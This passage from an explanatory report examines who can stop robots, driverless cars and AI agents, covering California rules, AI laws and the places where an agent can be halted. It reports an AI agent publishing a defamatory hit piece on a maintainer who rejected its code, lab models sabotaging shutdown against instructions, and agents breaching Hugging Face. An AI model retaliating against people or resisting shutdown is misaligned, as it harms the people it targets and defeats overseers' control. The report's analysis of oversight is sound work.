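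For a delivery robot, a reasonable order would be to wait a few seconds, explain, ask once and then look for a way round. Waiting for strangers to help could take a long time. On the Sydney campus, somebody helped about once every half hour, though the researchers spent part of that time doing interviews and driving the robot back to its starting point.

A robot can go around a parked bicycle or a group of friends talking. But if somebody steps sideways to block the new route as well, that person clearly wants the robot to stop, and may know about broken glass or a police cordon ahead. The robot should treat the second block as an instruction to stop and call its operator, who can ask the person why.

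If someone like Marvin blocks a delivery robot, the operator could send it by another street or bring it home, and the company would lose one delivery at most. The robot wouldn't have to persuade the person to move. Driverless cars are a harder case because a blocked car may have a frightened passenger inside.

None of the experiments compared all these responses, and none involved an angry adult blocking a working delivery robot, so this order is partly guesswork. The best-supported advice is that designers shouldn't rely on a robot's verbal protests to stop people from teasing it.

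Recording needs its own limits. Video can show that a man kicked a robot, or that the robot hit him first, so both sides should be able to obtain it. Otherwise, the company should delete it. A robot that threatens to post a person's face online is punishing them, which doesn't help clear its path.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

A software agent has already punished someone for refusing it. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation that AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required every new piece of code to involve a human who could show that they understood it.

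Strangers had pushed other OpenClaw agents into large concessions, but this one wrote a blog post attacking Shambaugh and, as Willison (2026) noted at the time, linked to it from the closed request. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the opening of Shambaugh's account, in which he says the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and speculated that he felt threatened and insecure. It also looked up personal information about him, presented invented details as facts, and accused him of prejudice.

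Shambaugh had an ordinary reason for refusing. He had set the task aside for newcomers, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to fix the problem himself. He argues in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this teaching effort is wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

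The attack partly worked. Checking the agent's claims took far more effort than believing them, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to the agent's post and hadn't read his.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After other people objected to the attack, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack.

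The operator also published the agent's instruction file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, not to let humans bully it, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human posed as an agent at 5%. The agent's code request, its attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and it produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator is anonymous and could have made up the explanation. Which of these happened affects who deserves the blame, but an agent should not carry out an attack like this on its own initiative or on its owner's orders.

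### Persistence, appeal and retaliation

One better response to the refusal would have been to persist, which means trying again for the same result by acceptable means. For example, the agent could have supplied measurements from several machines, which would have addressed the maintainers' eventual doubt about the speed gain. Persistence is fair as long as each attempt adds something, unlike submitting the same code fifty times to wear people down.

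The agent could also have appealed the refusal to someone with the authority to decide what happened next, most usefully its own operator. Matplotlib required a human who understood the change, so the agent could have passed on that rule and asked whether the operator wanted to study the code and take part. The operator's instruction, "You respond, dont ask me", ruled out the only option that might have satisfied the rule. Even with the operator involved, the task would have been a poor choice because it was reserved for beginners.

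The agent's attack on Shambaugh was retaliation because it punished him for refusing. One way to tell the three apart is to ask what happens to a person who doesn't change their mind. New measurements and a message to the operator would have left Shambaugh no worse off. The attack damaged his reputation whether or not he gave in, and it was a warning to other maintainers of what might happen if they refused.

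Public criticism is harder to classify. A human programmer who writes that Matplotlib rejects good code because of who wrote it is making a legitimate complaint about a policy. An agent could draft the same complaint, but it shouldn't publish anything about a named person until its principal has read it and agreed to take responsibility for it. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people. In this case the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

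Appeals can be unfair too. If the agent had told its operator only that a prejudiced maintainer was blocking good work, the operator could not have made a sensible decision. An honest appeal includes the reason for the refusal, even the parts that count against the agent. The agent should refuse if the principal then orders an attack, and drop the request if the principal doesn't answer. Calling a remote operator when someone blocks a delivery robot is also an appeal, provided the operator hears what that person has to say.

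The agent's apology didn't undo the harm, because the attack stayed online. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site later withdrew the article. Shambaugh could close the agent's request but had no way to stop the agent, so he asked the operator to shut it down. He also asked GitHub, the site that hosts the project, not to delete the agent's account, because it was the public record of what the agent had done.

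## Driverless cars: riders, police, pedestrians and saboteurs

A delivery robot can usually give way to someone who blocks it, with very little loss to the company, but a driverless car may have a frightened rider inside and a fire engine waiting behind it. Riders, the company's remote staff, the police and pedestrians can all have reasons to stop the same car or get it moving again, and their reasons often conflict.

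California has set out these people's powers in unusual detail, partly because it has so many driverless cars. By September 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month there, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### What each person can do

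| | Stop | Redirect | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Asks the car to pull over | Changes the destination | Continues the trip |
| Remote staff | Immobilise the car | Give it a new goal, or in some cases drive it | Send it on |
| Police, firefighters, dispatchers | Flash their lights, open a door or phone the company | Have the car moved, or order the whole fleet out of an area | Tell the company that the car may go |
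| Pedestrian | Stands in the way or calls 911 | No direct means | Steps aside |

**Riders** in a Waymo can tell it to pull over, using the app or a screen in the car, but the car chooses the spot. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for commercial driverless services, also requires a way for riders and remote staff to talk if something endangers them or other people on the road. (The DMV is the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits.)

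Riders are principals, but the company that owns the car can overrule them. In July 2026 a Waymo waited in a San Mateo car park until police arrived for the teenagers inside, who were accused of drinking and shooting water-bead guns (Police1, *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*, 2026). Two months later San Francisco police detained two riders and found a rifle in the car (Police1, *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders carrying ghost gun*, 2026). Both headlines attribute the call to the car, though a member of staff probably made it.

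**Remote staff** work as assistants or drivers. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, but the car still drives itself. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, both must be able to immobilise the car.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). The bill it analyzes would at that stage have required one for every five, but the legislature dropped the ratio before passing it. The analysis cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervising automated vehicles did best with five and could cope with brief surges of up to nine. Overworked supervisors therefore miss stops, but those with as few as three vehicles tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and step in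 unnecessarily, which leads to wrongful stops. The comparison with Waymo is loose, because some of its 3,000 cars are parked and its assistants mostly answer requests from cars instead of watching them continuously.

**Police and firefighters** have the widest powers of anyone outside the company. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), a car should pull over when a police vehicle behind it flashes its lights, and stay there until the traffic stop ends. Opening any door keeps a stationary car from driving off. Under the guide, emergency crews should break a window if the doors are locked and they need to get in immediately.

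To drive the car by hand, police officers have to phone Waymo or press a button on the steering wheel, identify themselves and wait for staff to authorise manual mode. Until then, the car's power button won't turn it off. The Culver City Police Department (2024) gave its officers much the same instructions. Waymo has in effect separated stopping the car from redirecting it, since officers must prove their identity to drive it but not to stop it by opening a door.

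Since 1 July 2026, California law has required a driverless-car company to answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. Officials include dispatchers, police and other first responders, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. An official can also send a geofencing message to make driverless cars leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. Each message must include its duration, so the cars can return automatically unless somebody extends it.

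An impostor could clear a district of robotaxis with one fake geofencing message. The law partly guards against this by having officials notify the company in advance, after which the company has 30 working days to set up arrangements with them.

From July 2028, traffic and parking officers will get some of these powers too. The law described in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will let them summon a technician to a stuck car. It also covers commercial cars that a firefighter can't drive because they have no manual controls, such as Zoox's. The company's remote staff must be able to move such a car as an official directs, switch it off until the official releases it, or put it in neutral so that the official can push it.

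**Pedestrians** get no direct help from any of these rules. The phone line is for officials. Anyone could reach it by scanning the code on a Waymo's window, but the company asks callers which agency they work for. A pedestrian can call 911 and persuade the dispatcher, who can then reach the company in 30 seconds. Like the passenger alarm on a train, this is reasonable for a car that has been blocking a bus lane for ten minutes, but someone about to be run over has to depend on the car's own sensors.

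### Cars that started again too soon

In April 2022 police in San Francisco pulled over a car belonging to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, because it was driving at night without headlights. An officer walked up to it, found nobody inside and turned back towards the patrol car. The car then drove across the junction and stopped again with its hazard lights flashing. Cruise said the car had yielded to the police and then moved to the nearest safe place to stop. That may well be what its designers intended, but an officer can't safely approach a car that may move on its own during a traffic stop.

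A similar manoeuvre caused severe injuries on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of another Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then set off again and dragged her 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car was trying to pull over out of traffic, which would have been sensible after a minor bump.

Both cars stopped when they should have and then restarted themselves. A factory emergency stop prevents this by staying latched until someone resets it by hand. Waymo's guide describes procedures closer to that rule. After a collision, its cars brake to a halt and alert staff, and after a traffic stop, staff can check with the officer before a car continues.

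Making a car wait for a person's confirmation can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to proceed, and the requests piled up. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation counts 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times about stuck cars, once spending 53 minutes on hold, and eventually the mayor phoned the company's chief executive. Hundreds of cars had already stopped, and the dispatchers needed somebody to restart them or move them out of the way.

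The 30-second answering rule responds to this failure, but a quick answer helps little if the person answering is also dealing with dozens of other cars that have the same problem. The 2028 law therefore requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions its own planning identifies. If a shared fault strands much of a fleet, the company must also tell the city where the cars are and send technicians to those it can't recover remotely.

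The injury in October 2023 also exposed a weakness in the state's power over whole fleets. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it considered drastic. That August, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and been involved in a collision with a fire engine, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It withdrew the permit after the dragging, amid claims that Cruise had shown officials a video but paused it before the car dragged the woman. A regulator that has only a drastic power may wait too long to use it. Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to order smaller measures, such as fewer cars, shorter hours or a test driver on board. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction under the new rules by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

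### People who could not get a car to wait

In October 2025, KitKat, a cat well known in San Francisco's Mission district, crawled under a stationary Waymo. Security footage shows a woman crouching beside the car and trying to coax him out, but it pulled away and killed him. She was within reach of the car and knew the cat was there, which the car apparently hadn't detected, but she could only have stopped it by blocking it with her body. Moving in front of the bumper would probably have worked, but she would have had to realise within seconds that the car was about to leave and that crouching at its side wouldn't delay it.

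The case involved a cat, but a toddler reaching for a ball could end up in the same place. A marked stop button on the outside of the car that worked only while the car was stationary would have suited her well. Nobody can press a button on a moving car anyway, and holding a parked one for another minute is one of the least harmful stops a stranger could make. Pranksters would certainly use the button, but they can already stop a car by standing in the road.

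Police sometimes have to use their bodies or vehicles to block a driverless car too. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic on a freeway south of San Francisco to clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo approached the stopped line and edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars. It hesitated, the officers closed the gap, and it fell back into line.

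Waymo's guide covers a police car that comes up from behind with its lights flashing, and in it Waymo promises more generally that its cars respond to officers' customary instructions. In this case the instruction was a row of slow vehicles ahead, which every human driver understood. Although the officers had full legal authority over the car, they succeeded by leaving it no room to pass, the same method a protester would use.

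### Cones and blocked riders

In 2023 activists in San Francisco discovered that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car would immobilise it. They were protesting against the expansion of Cruise and Waymo, and the city shared their grievance. That January its transportation authority had asked the state to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially across the city, and reported unplanned stops that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours.

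A cone placed on a driverless car works much like a factory's emergency stop, because anyone can use it and the car stays stopped until someone lifts the cone off. But nobody designed this way of stopping the car to be safe. The car halts wherever it is, possibly in front of an ambulance, so the activists were causing the same kind of obstruction they complained about.

The people who stopped the cars were objecting to policy, as Carolyn Marvin was in Philadelphia, and the cars were usually doing nothing dangerous at the time. A rider late for a hospital appointment loses the same amount of time whether or not that makes the stops wrongful.

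A more clearly wrongful stop happened in San Francisco in September 2024, when two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car waited, as it would for any pedestrian, and she was stuck until they lost interest, because getting out would have put her on the street with them. A human driver would probably have backed up and driven around the men, or at least honked.

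Waymo keeps its cars from driving with a door open so that firefighters can work on them safely and nobody falls out. But this also means that an attacker who opens a door stops the car from driving away. The locks therefore protect the rider's chance of escape as well as keeping the attacker out, so staff who can unlock doors remotely for police need to be sure they are talking to police.

### The game of chicken

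Pedestrians and drivers who want the same bit of road are playing what game theorists call chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Each wants the other to give way, and both dread a collision. The table lists the pedestrian's payoff first and the car's second, in invented units where 1 stands for a few seconds saved.

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
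|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Suppose the pedestrian thinks that the car will drive on with probability d. Stepping out is worth (1 − d) − 1,000d on average, and waiting is worth −d. Stepping out is better when:

1 − 1,000d > 0, or d < 0.001

If even one driver in 500 is drunk, looking at a phone or stubborn, the pedestrian does better to wait. Careful drivers benefit too, because a pedestrian can't easily tell them from the others. If a driverless car always yields, the chance that it won't stop is zero, so the pedestrian always does better to step out.

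Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, concluded in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that pedestrians would be able to behave with impunity around driverless cars. He thought this could make city neighbourhoods friendlier to people on foot, but he also expected it to slow the cars down and discourage people from adopting them. For most of the last century pedestrians have yielded because cars can kill them, and there is no obvious reason why a robotaxi company should have the same advantage over them.

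The same calculation applies to the two men in San Francisco, who were not trying to cross. They got something out of harassing a stranger and faced almost no risk, because they could rely on the car not to hit them.

Experiments suggest that most people don't exploit the cars as readily as the table implies. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and observed 67 people who met the apparently empty car at a crossing and a traffic circle. The pedestrians generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. In *Examining Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions in Virtual Reality* (2019), Camara, Dickinson and colleagues found that most people who crossed in front of a simulated driverless car did not expect it to stop.

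The people in these experiments were new to the cars, though, and Millard-Ball's argument is about people who have learned that a car always yields. Someone who has lived among robotaxis for three years may be much bolder. The participants also had no wish to annoy anybody. Even if 99.9% of pedestrians caused no trouble, the rest could still trap riders every night.

### When obstruction pays

If the car can't threaten people, the law can try to. A person who thinks only of their own gain will obstruct a car when:

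G > p × F

An obstructor breaks even when pF = G, where G is what the obstruction is worth to them, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. If blocking a car for a laugh is worth 5 dollars and the fine is 250 dollars, the break-even chance is 5/250, or 2%. That may be harder to achieve than it sounds. If police identify one obstructor in ten and prosecutors pursue one in five of those, the chance of a penalty is only just 2%.

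The gain from a prank, G, varies a lot between people. Someone who films the prank for a large audience may value it at 50 dollars, and deterring them would require a 20% chance of being fined. An activist may want to be arrested because an arrest attracts reporters, in which case a penalty increases G. Marvin's arrest does not seem to have changed her mind. Fines therefore work best against casual pranks, and a city that wants fewer cones would probably achieve more by dealing with the blocked bus lanes that provoked them.

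A fine can also discourage people with good reasons. A passer-by might step out to stop a car because a cyclist is lying in the road beyond it. She gains nothing, and if she fears a 1% chance that a court will misunderstand, she faces an expected loss of 2.50 dollars. Many people would still help, but a fine heavy enough to deter the film-maker would discourage her too. Any penalty for stopping a driverless car therefore needs an exception for reasonable cause, like the one on Britain's railways, and the exception should explicitly cover honest mistakes.

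In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance, which identifies the alleged violation and the car (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 38752*). *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* gives the starting date as 1 July 2026.

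The notice carries no set penalty. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends largely on the company to report itself. F could still be large if the DMV restricted a company's permit after enough notices, but it is not yet clear what the department will do with them.

Under the 2028 law, a court will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician, and up to $5,000 for failing to send technicians as the law requires. Violations should usually be detected, because the officials who report an obstruction are the people it is delaying. The DMV is also supposed to publish quarterly figures on how companies respond, which may matter more to a large company than the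 fine.

### Protecting the rider without threatening the pedestrian

Driverless cars have to keep yielding to anyone in front of them, because the software can't distinguish a harasser from a person pointing at a child behind the wheels. The rider should not be able to override this, since a button that made the car push forward would let an angry or drunk passenger run somebody over.

While it waits, the car can still keep the doors locked, tell the rider that it has detected the people outside, and reverse or turn away if the road is clear. These measures seem sensible, but nobody appears to have tested how well they work against people determined to keep a car where it is.

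**Calling a person** is better supported by evidence. In San Mateo and San Francisco, someone at Waymo noticed the riders' behaviour, stopped the car and got the police to come. Staff should also be able to do this when riders need help. The power cut showed that one fault could overwhelm the small group of people who provide that help. California guarantees officials an answer within 30 seconds, but its rule about talking to riders sets no time limit, and a rider surrounded by strangers needs the same guarantee.

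Robotaxis have many cameras, and recording people who obstruct a car makes a penalty more likely. But the legal duty to keep recordings is narrow. California requires a car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. If two men block a car for five minutes without touching it, that duty doesn't apply, so the rider depends on the company to keep the footage. She can't simply ask the police to get it, because Waymo expects a warrant or other legal process, which protects the other people its cameras have filmed.

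California's new statistics will also miss most deliberate obstruction of robotaxis. Companies must report an immobilisation only when a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. If the people blocking a car leave and it carries on, the company doesn't have to report an immobilisation. Reports of hard braking will include the type of object that triggered it, but only for cars under a testing permit on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, where few pedestrians step in front of cars to make them stop.

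There is little record of prosecutions for attacks on driverless cars. The New York Times reported in December 2018 that people had attacked Waymo's test vans at least 21 times in Chandler, Arizona, over about two years, by throwing rocks, slashing tyres and trying to force them off the road. The company was often reluctant to press charges, which may have been good public relations but kept the chance of prosecution close to zero. The vans generally had a safety driver who could take over and drive away, which a rider alone in a blocked robotaxi can't do.

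Driving more assertively would change pedestrians' incentives. With the payoffs above, they would be deterred only if they believed they had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hit. No company could defend a policy of carrying out that threat, and the people most likely to ignore it are small children, drunks and those trying to prevent an accident.

Milder kinds of assertiveness are easier to accept. A car can creep forward to signal that it is about to move, or take its turn at a junction instead of waiting for everybody else. Some evidence suggests that timid driving is dangerous as well as slow. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and in 2023 federal regulators investigated Cruise over complaints that its cars braked too hard. They closed the case the following year after a software recall. A person who jumps out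 in front of a moving robotaxi for fun can therefore injure its rider, or the driver behind, even if the car responds as it should.

But an assertive car may also try to get past people who have the right to stop it. The Waymo on the freeway was looking for a gap in a line of slow traffic, as an assertive driver would, but the line was there on police orders. Designers could make cars more assertive about taking their turn among other vehicles while keeping them cautious around pedestrians and anyone who might be directing traffic. Harassers could still trap a rider in such a car, and remote staff and the police they call would have to get her out.

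## What the law says about who may stop an AI system

California's rules for driverless cars specify which officials may halt a car and require the company to answer them within 30 seconds. General AI laws are much vaguer. Few require that anyone be able to stop a system. Those that do give that power to companies and governments, and a person whom the system is harming can usually only complain.

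### The European stop button

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help a bank decide whom to lend to. An agent that only sends unwanted email would probably not count. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, here the bank.

The deployer assigns somebody to oversee the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets this overseer bring the system to a halt in a safe state. But Perez points out that the Act doesn't say who may order the overseer to press the button, on what evidence, or what happens if stopping the system was a mistake.

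Article 26 also requires the bank to stop using the system, and to tell the provider and the national authority, if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. The provider writes those instructions, and the Act gives the bank no independent way to find out what they leave out. The bank suspends only its own use, so the system keeps running for the provider's other customers.

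Article 79 gives the authority wider powers. It can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within 15 working days at most, which is a long time if the system is injuring people now. If the company doesn't act, the authority can step in itself. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. However, no public authority can order anyone to press the Article 14 stop button.

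If the bank's system turns down a woman's loan application, the bank has to tell her that it used the system, and Article 86 lets her ask for a clear explanation of the part the system played. Under Article 85 she can complain to the authority if she thinks somebody has broken the Act, but the authority only has to take her complaint into account. Perez thinks this is the right design for loans and grades, because the applicant wants a new decision on her own case and doesn't need to stop everyone else's. This design would be of little use to someone in physical danger.

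Most of these duties haven't started yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then the Act doesn't require companies to fit the stop button. Perez writes that two of the authorities' powers start in August 2026, but it is unclear how much the authorities can do with those powers before the duties apply.

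### Korea, Vietnam and a bill in Congress

Korea has something closer to a public emergency stop. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" when lives or bodies are in imminent danger, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build such a shutdown, so an agency could ask for one that doesn't exist. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no agency in charge of it, would work in an emergency.

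A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties. The minister can give this order only after an investigation, which a complaint can start.

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help resolve it, and state agencies may require a suspension when necessary. Systems that were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority may order a system suspended if it finds a risk of serious harm, even before an incident occurs.

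No American law written for AI lets anyone order a running system to halt. Supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office make this their main argument for the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. Congress. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident", which means at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from conduct nobody intended, sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, or a loss of control.

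The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It probably wouldn't cover a delivery-robot company or a platform like iLands, though it might cover the developer of the underlying model. An accident in which a robot breaks one pedestrian's leg would also fall far below the bill's threshold for harm.

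Companies that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. They could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and then go to court, but asking wouldn't suspend the order.

| Law | Who may order or carry out a stop | What has to happen first | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseer, deployer, provider or national authority | Depends on the power: a risk or a breach of the Act | Complain, or ask for an explanation |
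| Korea's two laws | Head of any central agency; science minister | Imminent harm to life or body; a breach found by investigation | Complain of a breach |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | Has no stated part in the stop |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Has no part |

Governments can also make wrongful stops, which is a reason to allow appeals. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued another with the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

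The bill also doesn't specify when a company may switch its system back on. Aviation has a better rule for this. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. When the regulator lifted the order in November 2020, each aircraft still needed a specified list of corrections before it could fly again.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Three of these (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older Korean law) are aimed at a system in operation. The other four require stopping something else. California's, for example, requires a provider to cancel the licence of a customer who has disabled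 the labels on AI-generated content.

The count is low partly because of what he chose to include. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are technical standards, company policies or other voluntary commitments and principles. He leaves out rules for activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so the count excludes California's powers over robotaxis.

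He also leaves out any stop that affects only one user. China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require the provider to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave, but this doesn't count because the chatbot keeps running for everyone else. A law requiring email agents to honour every unsubscribe request wouldn't count either, though Jeff Sebo would probably have found that stop the most useful.

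### What halted 241 harmful systems

Perez had two language models classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. He started with 1,400 and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was over didn't count as a stop. For example, in 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but Perez records the case as one with no stop.

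Companies themselves decided to make 76 of the 241 stops, including Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch. Regulators and other officials made 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud companies 34. A technical control inside the system triggered the remaining 32. The figures have no separate category for stops by bystanders, so they can't show how often a bystander succeeded.

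Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632 a stop was possible but something was missing. Usually this was the legal authority to require it, but for agents it was usually the technology:

| Kind of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that only produce an output | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
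| Agents | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

The reversal rests on only 35 incidents, and the 30 in the last column include fifteen vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. "Technology missing" also doesn't necessarily mean that the machine lacked a stop button. Perez puts the mall robot in this column because it couldn't detect the hazard in time. A button would probably not have saved the child from being bumped, because nobody saw it coming. So the figures support better sensors at least as much as they support stop buttons.

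Another finding in his numbers may matter more. Somebody or something stopped 38 of the 120 incidents with agents, or about 32%. Of the remaining 82, 35 had something missing, and in the other 47 a stop was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station. That was the most common failure with agents.

However, an unused stop can be hard to distinguish from a missing one. If a company can switch off its own system but has no duty to, one reader might call that stop available and another might call it missing. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents independently under fixed rules. They agreed on whether AI was central to an incident 91% of the time and on what had stopped it 80% of the time, but on whether a stop had been feasible only 60% of the time. After correcting for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement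 and 0 is no better than guessing.

Perez settled the models' disagreements with rules he had registered in advance and by judging many of the hard cases himself. He also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five. Nobody measured how well the models agreed on whether law or technology was missing. One of his rules classified harm from deepfakes and similar content as legal, which accounts for much of the 506. The rate of incidents without a stop is more reliable. It was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

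Perez found only two recorded cases of an AI system resisting being stopped. In one, a Cruise car drove away from San Francisco police, though it may only have been moving to a safer place to stop.

### Six places to halt an agent

Agents resist shutdown more often in the laboratory. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

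Perez concludes that a stop has to act from outside the model, on the ordinary program that carries out its requests, as Ash's failure to stop replying also suggested. Somebody can change the password to an agent's mail account, for example, whatever the model says. He identifies six places where people can halt an agent:

| Place | What a halt there does | What gets past it | Who usually controls it |
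|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions it has already issued | Model's developer |
| Connections to tools and services | Cuts off email, payments or another tool | The program may retry or find another tool | Deployer |
| The program's server | Shuts the program down | The program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
| The model's servers | Stop answering the program | Actions the program has already begun | Model's developer |
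| The processors | Withholds computing power | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only buying them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Switches off the equipment | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

None of the six can recall an email that has already been sent. Control over the agent that sent the letter to Rob Pike was divided. Sage could have shut down the program, but the model belonged to Anthropic, which could have withdrawn it only by taking it away from everybody else who used it. Completely halting such an agent may require several companies to act together, possibly in different countries. No law Perez surveyed requires a halt in more than one place at once. Containing the Conficker computer worm after 2008 took a similar alliance of volunteer companies. One participant said later that the group couldn't force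 its members to do anything, because they would have quit.

This is less of a problem for small agents. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer controls nearly all six places and can unplug the computer.

The EU AI Act can make the division worse by moving the duty to act to the company less able to do it. If a second company puts its own name on a high-risk system or modifies it substantially, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the model but owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help in complying with the Act.

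### How Hugging Face stopped agents it could not identify

The table lists the deployer as controlling an agent's connections, but whoever runs a system the agent connects to can also stop it from their side. Hugging Face did this to OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed data. The agents then collected passwords and keys and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. According to SecurityBrief UK, the break-in was flagged by Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to separate important security signals from routine ones. The company then used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events.

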